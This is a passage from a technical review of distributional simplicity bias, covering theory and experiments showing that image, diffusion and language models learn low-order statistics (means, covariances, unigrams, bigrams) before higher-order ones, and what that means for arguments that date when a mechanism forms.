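This part of the argument is exact if the data have finite moments and the loss equals its Taylor series over the whole range of the data. Images meet the first condition because pixel values are bounded. ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero for negative inputs, fail the second because of the kink at zero, but smooth functions can approximate them arbitrarily closely. It also follows that if the terms up to order $k$ account for nearly all the loss, the network will have nearly the same average loss on any two data sets that share their first $k$ moments.

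The argument that networks learn low-order moments first is heuristic. Belrose and colleagues scale every input to lie between 0 and 1, which makes higher moments smaller, and the factorials in the denominators shrink the later terms further. For a pixel that is black half the time and white half the time, the second moment around the mean is 1/4 and the fourth is 1/16. After division by 2 and 24, the fourth-order term is 48 times smaller than the second-order one if the derivatives are equal. A new network should therefore be sensitive mainly to low orders. During training the derivatives become correlated with the matching moments, which can enlarge the later terms, and Belrose and colleagues suppose that these terms become important roughly in order. They also suggest that gradient descent would work on the early terms first because those account for more of the initial loss.

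This reasoning has gaps. The number of distinct moments rises steeply with their order. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which have about 4.7 million second moments and 4.8 billion third moments. Belrose and colleagues expect the moments to shrink enough to roughly offset their growing number, but this assumes independent inputs, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent. They also assume that the derivatives of an untrained network are well behaved. The equation describes a fixed network, so it can't show how gradient descent will change the derivatives. The single-neuron derivation does describe how the weights change, but it applies to almost no network used in practice.

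### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise that researchers have added to images. It can then generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in steps. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) analysed a simple case, a denoiser with a single neuron. They proved that it learns simple statistics before more complex ones, and how long the delay between the two lasts.

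The artificial inputs consist of $d$ numbers and look like plain noise in every direction except two. Along direction $u$, the inputs are Gaussian but vary more than the noise, so the covariance reveals $u$. Along direction $v$, they vary exactly as much as the noise but aren't Gaussian, and the fourth cumulant is the lowest that reveals $v$. Each training step uses a new input to adjust the neuron's weight vector $w$ slightly, then rescales $w$ to length 1.

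A random vector in $d$ dimensions is almost at right angles to any given direction, and its overlap $\alpha$ with that direction is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Early in training, each step increases the overlap by an amount proportional to

$$\alpha^{k-1}$$

where $k$ is the lowest order of statistic that the data contain along that direction and that the neuron is able to exploit. For $u$, $k$ is 2 and the increase is proportional to $\alpha$. For $v$, $k$ is 4 and it is proportional to $\alpha^3$. With 100 input numbers the overlap starts at about 0.1, so the two increases are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.001, constants aside. Bardone and colleagues prove that the neuron finds $u$ after a number of samples only slightly larger than $d$, but needs at least about $d^3$ to find $v$. For 100 input numbers, $d^3$ is a million.

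That delay would suit an exclusion argument, but it depends on the data. Every input has a random position along $u$ and another along $v$, and the delay occurs when the two are independent. If they are positively correlated, and the initial weights have components of the same sign along both directions, the neuron learns $v$ from nearly as few samples as $u$.

Natural images may be closer to the correlated case. When Bardone and colleagues trained a standard denoising network on small photographs, higher-order statistics began to help it after about 1,000 steps. They note that the theory for isolated higher-order structure predicts much slower learning, and they attribute the discrepancy to that isolation. If they are right, the theory that best fits real images doesn't guarantee a long gap between learning simple statistics and learning higher-order ones.

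The result also depends on the training procedure. If the weights are not rescaled to length 1, they shrink to zero for many common activation functions, and the neuron never learns $v$. A wide two-layer network trained with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, did learn $v$ with activation functions that would have prevented the single neuron from learning it.

### Learning in steps

Another body of theory concerns networks whose error stays level for long periods and then drops suddenly. One explanation is that training passes close to a series of saddle points, where the gradient is zero. Learning almost stops near these points, even though some change to the weights would still reduce the error.

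In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) call a solution simple if the architecture could produce the same outputs with few units. A unit is a neuron, an attention head or a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across an image). This definition comes much closer than DSB to describing an order in which components are learned.

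When a network with one neuron has reached the lowest error it can, its gradient is zero. Adding a second neuron, either with zero weights or as a copy that splits the output weight with the first, leaves the network's function unchanged and its gradient at zero. The best solution of a small network is therefore also a point of zero gradient in every larger one, usually a saddle. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates and stay identical, and a neuron that starts at zero can stay there, so a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time. Zhang and colleagues prove these facts for fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, including those in deep networks.

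The facts show that a path through increasingly complex solutions exists, but not that training follows it. Zhang and colleagues analysed training in two-layer networks that start with very small weights, and found two different reasons why it proceeds in steps.

In linear networks, including convolutional ones, the data determine the steps in learning. The weights grow exponentially along each direction in the input, at a rate $s$ that measures how strongly that direction correlates with the target. If the initial weights are about 0.01 and the two strongest directions have rates of 2 and 1, the weights along the second have reached only about 0.1 when those along the first reach 1. Every neuron takes part in every step, so a researcher could not date the formation of any single neuron.

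In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention, the steps come from the random initial weights. A head grows roughly as $dv/dt = v^2$, so a small lead becomes a large one. If one head starts at 0.01 and another at 0.008, the second is only at 0.04 when the first reaches 1. The random seed therefore determines which head develops first, and two runs on the same data could differ in that order without differing in anything that matters to the computation.

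Simulations were consistent with this account. Giving all directions equal strength removed every plateau but the first in a linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention. Adding heads to linear self-attention also shortened them, whereas adding neurons to a linear network made little difference.

The theory is less complete for networks closer to those used in practice. Zhang and colleagues use simulations to show steps in two-layer ReLU networks and several deep networks, and they conjecture about which kind of step a deep network will take. They don't generally expect steps in two-layer networks with the S-shaped tanh function, or in networks that start with large random weights.

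In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) prove that the fastest way out of the initial plateau favours a single direction in the later layers. They suggest, but don't prove, that training then visits a series of increasingly complex saddles.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, study fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, one output and a target built from several nonlinear features. They find that the length of the first plateau depends on

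$$\Gamma = \lVert \mathbb{E}[yx] \rVert$$

which is the strength of the simple correlation between the inputs and the target. For two equally common classes labelled +1 and −1, the vector inside is half the difference of the class means, the same quantity that starts the single neuron moving. So there is some support in deep networks for the claim that means come first.

The length of the plateau also depends on how many layers start with small weights. Cutting the initial size of those weights from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the plateau roughly twice as long if there are two such layers, and about 100 times as long if there are four. But all the target's features that contribute to the correlation emerge together when the plateau ends, in fixed proportions, so nobody could use this first step to order them. The theory also requires $\Gamma$ to be greater than zero, which excludes XOR.

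All these derivations assume plain gradient descent. Muon, a newer training method that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 adopted, rescales each update so that it has equal strength in every direction it contains. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares a simplified version with gradient descent. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns a direction of strength $s$ after a time proportional to $1/s$, so it learns the strongest direction first. Simplified Muon learns all directions at the same speed and finishes each after a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, so it finishes the weaker ones first. With strengths of 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker direction as the stronger one, while simplified Muon takes half as long. The paper reports a similar contrast for linear attention, where gradient descent develops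 the heads one by one and simplified Muon develops them all at once.

An argument that rules out a mechanism by assuming that the network learns the strongest pattern first could therefore be sound for one network and wrong for another with the same design and data but a different training method. Researchers who make such an argument need to know the training method.

### Low frequencies first

Networks also tend to learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones, a tendency called spectral bias. Frequency here means how quickly the output rises and falls as the input changes, not how often a pattern occurs. If the target is the sum of a long wave and a short ripple, a network will usually fit the long wave first.

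*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists spectral bias among several notions of simplicity that aren't equivalent. Biderman and colleagues distinguish spectral bias, which concerns the frequencies that make up the function a network has learned, from DSB, which concerns the moments of the data. DSB can operate without spectral bias, as it does in the single neuron. When the neuron's weights turn from $m$ to $C^{-1}m$, its output varies along a new direction but, for weights of the same length, no faster than before. Evidence that a network learns low frequencies first therefore only weakly supports the claim that it learns covariances before fourth-order statistics.

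Biderman and colleagues consider it unclear which theory of simplicity bias explains the order in which OpenFold learns. OpenFold is a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. It seems to learn the spatial dimensions one after another, and its early predictions resemble the final structure flattened onto the directions in which it varies most. That looks like the strongest-first learning of linear networks.

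### Frequent patterns or simple ones

Biderman and colleagues suggest that both biases could come from a preference for frequent patterns, which happen to be simple in natural data. If so, the order of learning would be better evidence about the data than about the network, and would be little help in distinguishing two mechanisms learned from the same data.

In much of the theory, the order of learning depends heavily on the data. Equal correlations remove most of the steps in a linear network, and correlated structure removes the long delay in the diffusion model. But how often a pattern appears can't fully explain the order. In Bardone and colleagues' artificial data, every input contains both the covariance pattern and the fourth-order one, yet the neuron needs far more samples to learn the fourth-order one when the two patterns are independent. The difference comes from how gradient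 descent responds to statistics of different orders when the initial overlap is small.

An experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues also separates frequency from other influences. They added a bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, and the pixel's position indicated the digit. Every training image contained both clues, and the pixel was surely the simpler one. But a network trained by stochastic gradient descent relied on the digit's shape alone for much longer than one trained with Muon. At the end of training, it still relied more on the shape, while the Muon network relied more on the pixel.

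The proposed explanation is the strength of the clues, which also accounts for a further result. With a faint pixel, gradient descent did better than Muon on images that contained only the digit, but Muon did better when the pixel was brighter. So neither frequency nor simplicity, in the everyday sense, was enough to predict what the network would learn first. The experiment doesn't count against DSB, since both clues show up in the class means.

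*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory in which a pattern's frequency and complexity both matter. It treats learning as compression, which minimizes the length of a rule plus the length of whatever the rule fails to predict. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of error per example, while a complex rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The complex rule gives a shorter total only after 2,250 examples. If the pattern it captures is more common, it needs fewer examples to reach that point. In tests on partly artificial data, networks changed the features they used in the order the theory predicts. However, the theory is about how much data a network has, not how long it has trained. The two are closely linked when every training step uses new data, but much less so when a network sees the same examples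 many times.

Frequency and simplicity are especially hard to tell apart in text, because a short pattern is always at least as common as any longer pattern that contains it. For example, "hot tea" can't occur less often than "drank hot tea". A fairer test would compare a rare two-word pattern with a common three-word one. If language models learn the common three-word pattern first, anyone arguing that a component couldn't form until the model had learned three-word statistics would need to specify which three words.

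## Tests with altered images and text

The derivations cover single neurons and a few idealised networks. To test whether ordinary networks learn in the same sequence, researchers alter the statistics of the data and see how a network responds. Most of these tests use a clone, an artificial data set that matches the real one's statistics up to a chosen order and has little or no higher-order structure.

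Researchers can train one network on real data and another on a clone, then test both on real data. As long as the two score equally well, the structure missing from the clone has made no visible difference to learning. Alternatively, they can train a network only on real data and test its checkpoints on clones, as in the example of faces and landscapes, or on data altered in other ways.

### Training on clones

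Refinetti and colleagues trained networks on clones of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. For the Gaussian clone, they sampled each class's images from a Gaussian distribution with that class's mean and covariance. Apart from a slight distortion from clipping impossible pixel values, these images contain no information about the class beyond its mean and covariance.

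Refinetti and colleagues could not make a clone with the right third-order cumulants and none of higher order, because a distribution has either no cumulants beyond the covariance or infinitely many. They instead made a more realistic clone with ten generative adversarial networks (GANs), one per class. In a GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The standard version produced attractive images with the wrong covariance and sometimes the wrong mean, so they switched to the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), whose images matched the real ones on both. The most realistic clone, cifar5m, came from another group, which had sampled images from a diffusion model and labelled them with a separate classifier.

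They then trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on each data set from the same initial weights. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the Gaussian clone classified real photographs as accurately as the network trained on real photographs. The networks trained on the WGAN clone and cifar5m matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps, respectively. Each step used 128 images, so by step 50 a network had trained on 6,400 images, about an eighth of the training set.

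The 50-step result is the easiest to interpret, because the Gaussian clone lacks everything beyond the covariance. The 1,000- and 2,000-step results don't show when a network starts using third- or fourth-order statistics, because WGAN and cifar5m images have statistics of every order, probably all slightly wrong beyond the covariance. The cifar5m images are just the better imitation overall. If a network used third-order cumulants in full as soon as it went beyond covariances, these two clones should have stopped matching real images soon after step 50. They matched for much longer, and Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of each cumulant matters at that stage. So anyone who argues that an eye detector had to wait for third-order statistics has to specify which ones, as with three-word patterns in text.

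The order was the same in a two-layer network, a small convolutional network called LeNet, the much deeper DenseNet121 and a vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolutions. But training on more realistic clones didn't always produce better networks. In the long run, the two-layer network did better on real photographs after training on the Gaussian clone than after training on the WGAN clone, while the reverse was true for LeNet.

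Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 that had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and it learned faster but in the same order. They ran this test because the usual random starting weights might produce the order by themselves. A neuron with random weights adds up thousands of pixels, and such sums tend to look Gaussian whatever higher-order structure the image has. The pretrained network instead started with large, strongly correlated weights.

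They also considered whether results on real images diverge from those on the Gaussian clone because the network discovers subgroups within a class, each with its own mean and covariance. They merged the ten classes into two and trained LeNet on two clones, one with a single Gaussian per merged class and one with a Gaussian for each original class. Results from both clones matched those from real images for the same number of steps, so subgroups don't explain the first divergence. The more detailed clone gave better results only later.

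All these experiments compare accuracy, but two networks can be equally accurate while getting different photographs right. The network trained on photographs might also have used some higher-order structure from the start without gaining a measurable advantage. Researchers can avoid comparing networks by testing the checkpoints of one network on altered data, and they can do this directly with a network whose mechanism is in dispute.

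### Grafting and deletion

Belrose and colleagues tested image classifiers on two kinds of altered images. If a network uses only low-order statistics, it should label airplane photographs as cats when they are given the low-order statistics of cat photographs, and it should perform just as well on images with all higher-order structure removed.

For a single pixel, this grafting is a matter of shifting and stretching:

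$$x' = \mu_B + \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}(x - \mu_A)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the pixel's mean and standard deviation in the source class $A$ and the target class $B$. Suppose a pixel averages 100 in airplane photographs, with a standard deviation of 20, and 150 in cat photographs, with a standard deviation of 40. If its value in an airplane photograph is 110, the formula changes it to 170. For whole images, a matrix replaces the ratio, so that the covariances between pixels also match the target class's. Many matrices would do this, and Belrose and colleagues used optimal transport theory to find the one that changes the images least.

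They also used a gentler method that edits each pixel separately and largely preserves the correlations between pixels. When the target was goldfish, it darkened the grass in a photograph of a Pekinese and made the fur reddish, but the picture still clearly showed a dog.

If the edits had no effect, the networks should have kept choosing the source class and chosen the target class far less than 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. On CIFAR-10, every network chose the target class well over 10% of the time. On images with grafted means and covariances, ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, peaked above 40% after 1,024 steps. The pixel-by-pixel edits worked from about step 16 to step 4,096 and were most effective around step 512.

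Even at the peak, many edited images received other labels. Networks this early in training also misclassify many unedited photographs, so the 40% doesn't measure how much of the decision depends on low-order statistics. But the matrix doesn't give an image the target's higher-order statistics, so low-order statistics are the obvious explanation when a network labels an edited image as the target class.

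For the deletion test, Belrose and colleagues generated maximum-entropy samples. They drew these from the distribution that has the given means and covariances and the least additional structure, which is a Gaussian if pixel values have no limits. Because values that no photograph can have might affect a network's output, they also generated samples that stay within the valid range. For a first-order test, they drew each pixel independently from the values it takes in real images of the class.

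Accuracy on the independent-pixel images peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on images with the right covariances. On some data sets, some networks did better on independent-pixel images than on real photographs early in training. This can happen because independent noise in thousands of pixels largely cancels out in a weighted sum, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph depart from the average together, so their deviations cancel less.

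As training continued, the networks lost this ability, and their accuracy on altered images often fell below chance. The brightness comparison in the imaginary face-and-landscape network might similarly disappear, or it might remain but have less influence on the output than an eye detector. Either way, the finished network no longer classifies by low-order statistics alone. For image classification as a whole, this is strong evidence against the premise that the early mechanism is still responsible for the behaviour at the end of training. An exclusion argument would be more likely to work for a narrower behaviour that depends on low-order statistics throughout training.

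The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks and transformers and with two training methods, and network size made very little difference. The data mattered more. Networks trained on handwritten digits lost little of their early ability, probably because samples with the right means and covariances already look like digits. Networks trained on photographs of house numbers never beat chance on first-order samples. Belrose and colleagues suggest that house numbers vary so much in colour, font and background that first-order statistics barely help to identify the digit. The test never detects a means-only stage in such data, so researchers can't use the end of that stage to date anything.

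Exact tests of statistics beyond the covariance quickly become impractical. For colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, a full table of third-order statistics would need nearly eight terabytes. Belrose and colleagues had to match these statistics one slice at a time, and generating the samples took 36 hours on one processor, compared with about a minute for samples matched on second-order statistics.

### Diffusion models and textures

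Later experiments extended these tests beyond classification. Bardone and colleagues measured how well their denoising network predicted the noise added to greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and to clones. The figure of about 1,000 steps for this network comes from that test. At first the network did equally well on photographs, clones with only the right means, and clones with the right means and covariances. It then improved on the more detailed clones while its performance on the simpler ones levelled off, and finally did better on photographs than on either. They found the same sequence with CelebA, a set of face pictures. The classifiers' performance on simple clones collapsed, but the denoiser's only levelled off, so learning higher-order statistics doesn't always cause a collapse.

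Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, altered images by breaking them into waves. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). In images whose statistics are the same everywhere, such as close-ups of cloth, the amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels and the phases carry only higher-order structure. Phases matter a great deal to human viewers, who see a noisy bird in an image that combines the amplitudes of a snake photograph with the phases of a bird photograph.

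Researchers trained a two-layer network to distinguish cotton from lace and tested it on images whose phases they had swapped between the classes. In the first stage of learning, the network did about as well on the swapped images as on the originals, so it was relying on amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped images, which means it had started to use phases. This supports the usual order without requiring a generator or a Gaussian clone.

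In further experiments, Ricci and colleagues set every amplitude to 1, so that only phases distinguished the classes, and the network started learning considerably later. When they instead gave both classes the same natural amplitudes, phases were still the only difference between the classes, but the network learned significantly sooner than with flat amplitudes. The same contrast appeared in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet photographs and in networks trained on CIFAR-100, another photograph collection. In natural images, a few long waves account for much of the variation. They conjecture that this amplifies the phase signal carried by those waves, so that a network can find it with far fewer samples than the roughly cubic number they prove necessary when all amplitudes are equally strong.

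Low-order statistics can therefore speed up the learning of higher-order ones even when they give no information about the answer. When the two classes had identical amplitudes, the network couldn't have classified by amplitude first, but it still learned to use phases. Classifying by low-order statistics first is common but not required for using higher-order ones, so an exclusion argument that assumes it is required would fail on these images.

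Editing low-order statistics can also add information about the class to higher-order ones. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), researchers trained networks on images edited to give all classes equal means and covariances. In some cases, networks learned to use this added information after many passes through the data and ended up with a lower loss than on the original images, which the paper calls backfiring. Researchers who edit low-order statistics need to check what else has changed before attributing a network's response to the intended edit.

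### Clones of text

In text, the number of possible word combinations grows so fast that researchers can't count the high-order ones directly. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) instead trained small networks to learn these combinations. The networks predict a hidden token from the tokens on both sides. They resemble ordinary transformers, except that their attention weights don't depend on the text and the only nonlinear operation between attention layers is squaring.

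With one layer, the score of a candidate $s_i$ for the hidden position $i$ is a sum of separate contributions from the other tokens $s_j$:

$$\text{score}(s_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} f_{ij}(s_i, s_j)$$

Such a network can capture only interactions between pairs of tokens. A second layer receives the squared output of the first, which contains products of two tokens, so it can capture interactions among three tokens, counting the hidden one. Each further layer doubles the number of tokens that can interact with the hidden one, so $n$ layers can capture interactions up to order $2^{n-1}+1$. Two, four and six layers give orders 3, 9 and 33.

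These orders differ from the n in n-gram because a pair interaction can link tokens at opposite ends of a passage, while a bigram consists of neighbouring words.

Rende and colleagues made each clone by starting from real passages and repeatedly hiding a token, drawing a replacement from the small network's predictions, and accepting or rejecting it according to how plausible the result was under the network. The clones have some local order but make little sense. One clone, made from a collection of children's stories and limited to interactions among at most three tokens, contains the words "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

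They trained a four-layer model, similar to the language model BERT, to predict hidden tokens in the WikiText-103 data set, and tested it on clones throughout training. Its losses on the clones stayed close for about the first 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. Its loss on the low-order clones levelled off after about 60 epochs, while its loss on the high-order clone kept falling.

In the test on TinyStories, a data set of stories, the loss on the order-3 clone changed little after 10,000 steps, and the loss on the order-9 clone levelled off at about 30,000. The loss on the order-33 clone was still falling when training ended. A small GPT-style model, which predicts the next token from the earlier ones, also stopped improving on the low-order clones within 500 steps and continued to improve on the high-order ones. Learning in this order is therefore not limited to models that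 read text in both directions.

Rende and colleagues consider their sampling procedure the main limitation, because they can't rule out leftover correlations in the clones. If these correlations come from the original passages, they would make the low-order clones more like real text and would probably hide differences between the curves rather than create them.

A more serious problem is that the clones may differ in more than their maximum order. A deeper network might also learn pair and triple interactions more accurately, which would make the order-9 clone a better copy of the text at every order. The WikiText experiment also used a vocabulary of only 500 tokens, so it must have split many words into fragments, and some of the three-token interactions could reflect spelling. The experiments support a progression from simple to complex dependencies, but they don't establish when a model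 starts using three-word patterns.

### From sensitivity to mechanism

The main advantage of these tests is that researchers change the data themselves, so they don't have to infer what matters from a correlation between data and performance. Barez and colleagues argue that the strongest evidence about how data shape a model would come from controlled changes to its training data, but this takes so much computation that researchers rarely do it at realistic scale. Testing saved checkpoints on altered data takes much less, though it shows only how the network responds at each stage, not what it would have learned from different data.

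A change in sensitivity doesn't show which components respond. Refinetti and colleagues applied the clone test to their single neuron, which never gains a component, and it went through the same stages as the deep networks. Rende and colleagues connected the stages to particular layers only in a small synthetic task.

The tests also can't distinguish mechanisms that compute the same function, such as the two algorithms for XOR. Altered data can help only when the candidate mechanisms give different answers on untried inputs. For the brightness and eye mechanisms, a Gaussian clone would serve the same purpose as blurring the eyes. If the finished network still separated cloned faces from cloned landscapes almost perfectly, it couldn't depend on eye outlines to do so.

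For an exclusion argument, researchers need to know when in training a statistic starts to affect the network's answers, and average accuracy curves tend to put that point too late. Suppose higher-order structure changes a network's answer on one photograph in 200. In a test with 1,000 photographs, this would move accuracy by at most half a percentage point, while random sampling error at 50% accuracy is about 1.6 points. The curves would seem to coincide even though the statistic already had an influence. Swapping phases or grafting statistics within individual images should help, because researchers can then compare the network's answers before and after each edit.

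## Language models followed through pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Researchers can measure the learning order during this stage without altering any text. They build n-gram predictors by counting words in the training data, then compare the predictors' output with each checkpoint's predictions. If a model's predictions are closest to the unigram predictor's at step 100 and to the bigram predictor's at step 1,000, the current word began to influence its predictions between those steps.

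This requires a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w)\,\log_2 \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

where $P(w)$ is the n-gram predictor's probability for word $w$ and $Q(w)$ is the model's. It is zero when the two agree on every word. Suppose that after "hot" the bigram predictor gives "water" a probability of 1/2 and "tea" and "dog" 1/4 each, while the model gives "tea" 1/2 and the other two 1/4. The divergence is 0.25 bits. Researchers average this over thousands of positions in a text and plot the average against the training step.

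### Unigrams, then bigrams

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) compared how language models and children learn words. They trained two transformers, one like GPT-2 and one like BERT, and two LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. They tested about 200 checkpoints of each model on 611 words from a standard list of young children's vocabulary.

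Early in training, the LSTM's probability for "lollipop" dropped towards the word's overall frequency, even in sentences where "lollipop" was the correct word. The probability started above that frequency, at about 1 in 30,000, because an untrained model spreads its probability evenly over its vocabulary. We would expect this drop from a model that had so far learned only word frequencies, but not from one that was steadily getting better at using context.

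Measurements on 16,000 sequences confirmed that all four models approached the unigram predictor and then moved away from it. The move away matters because anything that learns to predict text will come to resemble word frequencies to some extent. Divergence from the bigram predictor also fell during the unigram stage, but Chang and Bergen attribute most of that fall to the overlap between the two predictors. The better evidence for a bigram stage came afterwards, when the models kept approaching the bigram predictor while moving away from the unigram one, and later moved away from the bigram predictor too.

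An LSTM has a built-in bias towards neighbouring words because it processes tokens in order. These transformers lacked that bias because their only information about a token's position came from learned vectors that started out random. At first, the previous word was no more prominent than one 50 places back. The transformers still went through a bigram stage, which led Chang and Bergen to suggest that the stages come from the task of predicting text.

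Word frequency also explained 91 to 94% of the variance in when the models learned each word (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 1% for children. This lends some support to the suspicion that networks learn simple patterns first partly because those patterns are common.

Chang, Tu and Bergen extended the comparison to longer n-grams in 2024. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), five training runs of a small GPT-2 model correlated most strongly with unigram probabilities at first, then with bigram probabilities, and so on up to at least 5-grams.

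### N-gram frequencies are moments

Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies and moments are the same quantities once text is in numerical form. The progression from unigrams to bigrams in language models is therefore related to the progression from means to covariances in image classifiers.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "hot" and "tea", and every text is two words long. Write "hot" as (1, 0) and "tea" as (0, 1), which is called a one-hot encoding. "Hot tea" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1). The average of the first digit over all texts is the share of texts that begin with "hot", so the mean of the encoded text is a list of unigram frequencies. The product of the first and fourth digits is 1 for "hot tea" and 0 for any other text, so the average of that product is the frequency of "hot tea". In general, let $x_{t,v}$ be 1 if word $v$ is at position $t$ and 0 otherwise. Then, for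 $n$ different positions,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[x_{t_1,v_1}\,x_{t_2,v_2}\cdots x_{t_n,v_n}\big] = P(v_1 \text{ at } t_1,\ v_2 \text{ at } t_2,\ \dots,\ v_n \text{ at } t_n)$$

The left side is a moment and the right side is an n-gram frequency. Higher powers add nothing new, because raising 0 or 1 to a higher power doesn't change it.

A language model first multiplies these digits by a matrix of learned numbers, which turns each word into a vector called an embedding. A second theorem shows that if two bodies of text have the same n-gram frequencies up to order $k$, their embeddings have the same moments up to order $k$, whatever the matrix contains. This is because each embedding entry is a weighted sum of digits, so a product of $k$ entries is a weighted sum of products of at most $k$ digits.

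Both theorems describe data, and neither implies that training proceeds in any particular order. They also define n-grams more broadly than most experiments do, because the words needn't be adjacent, as with the pair interactions in the clones of text. A model could therefore move well beyond a bigram predictor without using any statistic above second order. Belrose and colleagues left non-adjacent pairs out of their experiments because of the memory and storage that including them would require.

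### Pythia on artificial text

Belrose and colleagues generated text from n-gram predictors and measured how well Pythia models predicted it, rather than how closely the models imitated the predictors on real text. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and the unigram and bigram frequencies came from Pythia's training data. In the bigram text, each token depends only on the one before.

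The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first on unigram text and then on bigram text. On both, it then rose until about step 1,024 and fell again. On text generated from 3-grams, the loss levelled off at about the time it was rising on the simpler texts, and on 4-gram text it showed no such reversal. Changing the random seed made very little difference.

The first fall and the rise match the behaviour of the image classifiers, which became good at simple artificial images and then lost the ability, but the second fall is new. Belrose and colleagues hypothesise that the models had learned to work out the statistics of the strange text while reading it. To test this, they measured the loss at each position in the text for six checkpoints of the largest model. Frequencies stored in a model's weights should help it about as much at the 20th token as at the 2,000th, whereas a model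 that infers them from the text should improve as it reads. Early in training the loss was much the same at every position, but later in training it fell from the start of the text to the end.

The timing fits the hypothesis well for unigram text, where some improvement over the course of the text was visible by step 1,000. It fits less well for bigram text, where Belrose and colleagues place the improvement after step 8,000, although the loss had started falling again much earlier. They describe the evidence as correlational, and six checkpoints are too few to settle the question.

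If the hypothesis is right, a model predicts bigram text well by one mechanism at step 128 and by another at the end of training. Anyone making an exclusion argument who dated the behaviour to step 128 and assumed the mechanism never changed would then wrongly rule out the later mechanism. Loss at each position, unlike average loss alone, could reveal the mistake, and measuring it requires only the model's outputs.

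In the smaller models, the loss on these simple texts eventually rose again. Belrose and colleagues speculate that small models forget n-gram statistics as they learn more sophisticated patterns, while large models have the capacity to retain both.

### Transformers, Mamba and RWKV

The Pythia models are all transformers trained on the same collection of text. Michaelov and colleagues tested whether the order holds more widely, using 1,418 checkpoints from the Pythia models, GPT-2 models trained on a different collection, and 18 small models that they trained themselves. The 18 comprised six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models, and the three designs were trained on the same text in the same sequence. A transformer can access any earlier token directly. RWKV, a modern recurrent network, and Mamba, a state-space model, must instead store information from earlier tokens in a summary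 of fixed size.

Michaelov and colleagues tested on more than 110,000 English words, each in a natural sentence that neither training collection contained. For each word, they compared the model's log-probability with those of 1-gram to 5-gram predictors. When a five-word sequence had never occurred in the training data, the 5-gram predictor fell back on a shorter one, with a penalty. The researchers also calculated each word's semantic similarity to the preceding words by comparing its vector with their average vector. These vectors came from a separate, simpler model.

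In every design, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, then the correlation with bigrams, and so on for longer n-grams. As correlations with longer n-grams rose, those with shorter ones fell, and they fell furthest in the larger models. At every measured step from 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 small models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even between different designs.

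Since the predictors overlap, Michaelov and colleagues also fitted a regression that separates their contributions:

$$\log p_{\text{model}} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log p_{\text{1-gram}} + \beta_5 \log p_{\text{5-gram}} + \beta_s\, s$$

Here $s$ is the semantic similarity. The coefficient $\beta_1$ rose first, while $\beta_5$ dipped slightly below zero. Then $\beta_1$ fell and $\beta_5$ rose sharply, and eventually both leveled off. Word frequency still had some independent influence at the end of training, so the models gave common words more probability than their 5-gram probabilities warranted.

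At its best, the regression explained between 86 and 98% of the variance in a model's predictions, depending on the model. The fit peaked early in training, when the models did little more than reproduce word frequencies, and then dropped steeply, though it stayed above 50%. It dropped most in the largest Pythia models, as they began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks. So the abilities that people most want to explain probably depend largely on factors that the three quantities don't capture.

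Semantic similarity complicates the idea that models learn to use short contexts before long ones. Its correlation with the predictions appeared within the first 10 to 100 steps, even though it draws on every preceding word. It also kept a separate influence after the regression had accounted for unigrams and 5-grams. This is less surprising on the scale of moments, because an association between "kitchen" and "tea" ten words later involves only two words. Still, it would be unsafe to rule out a mechanism by assuming that a model can't use distant words until it has learned 5-grams. However, one of the two sets of word vectors partly measured word frequency, with a correlation of almost 0.7, and Michaelov and colleagues say that nobody has direct evidence that similarity causes the predictions.

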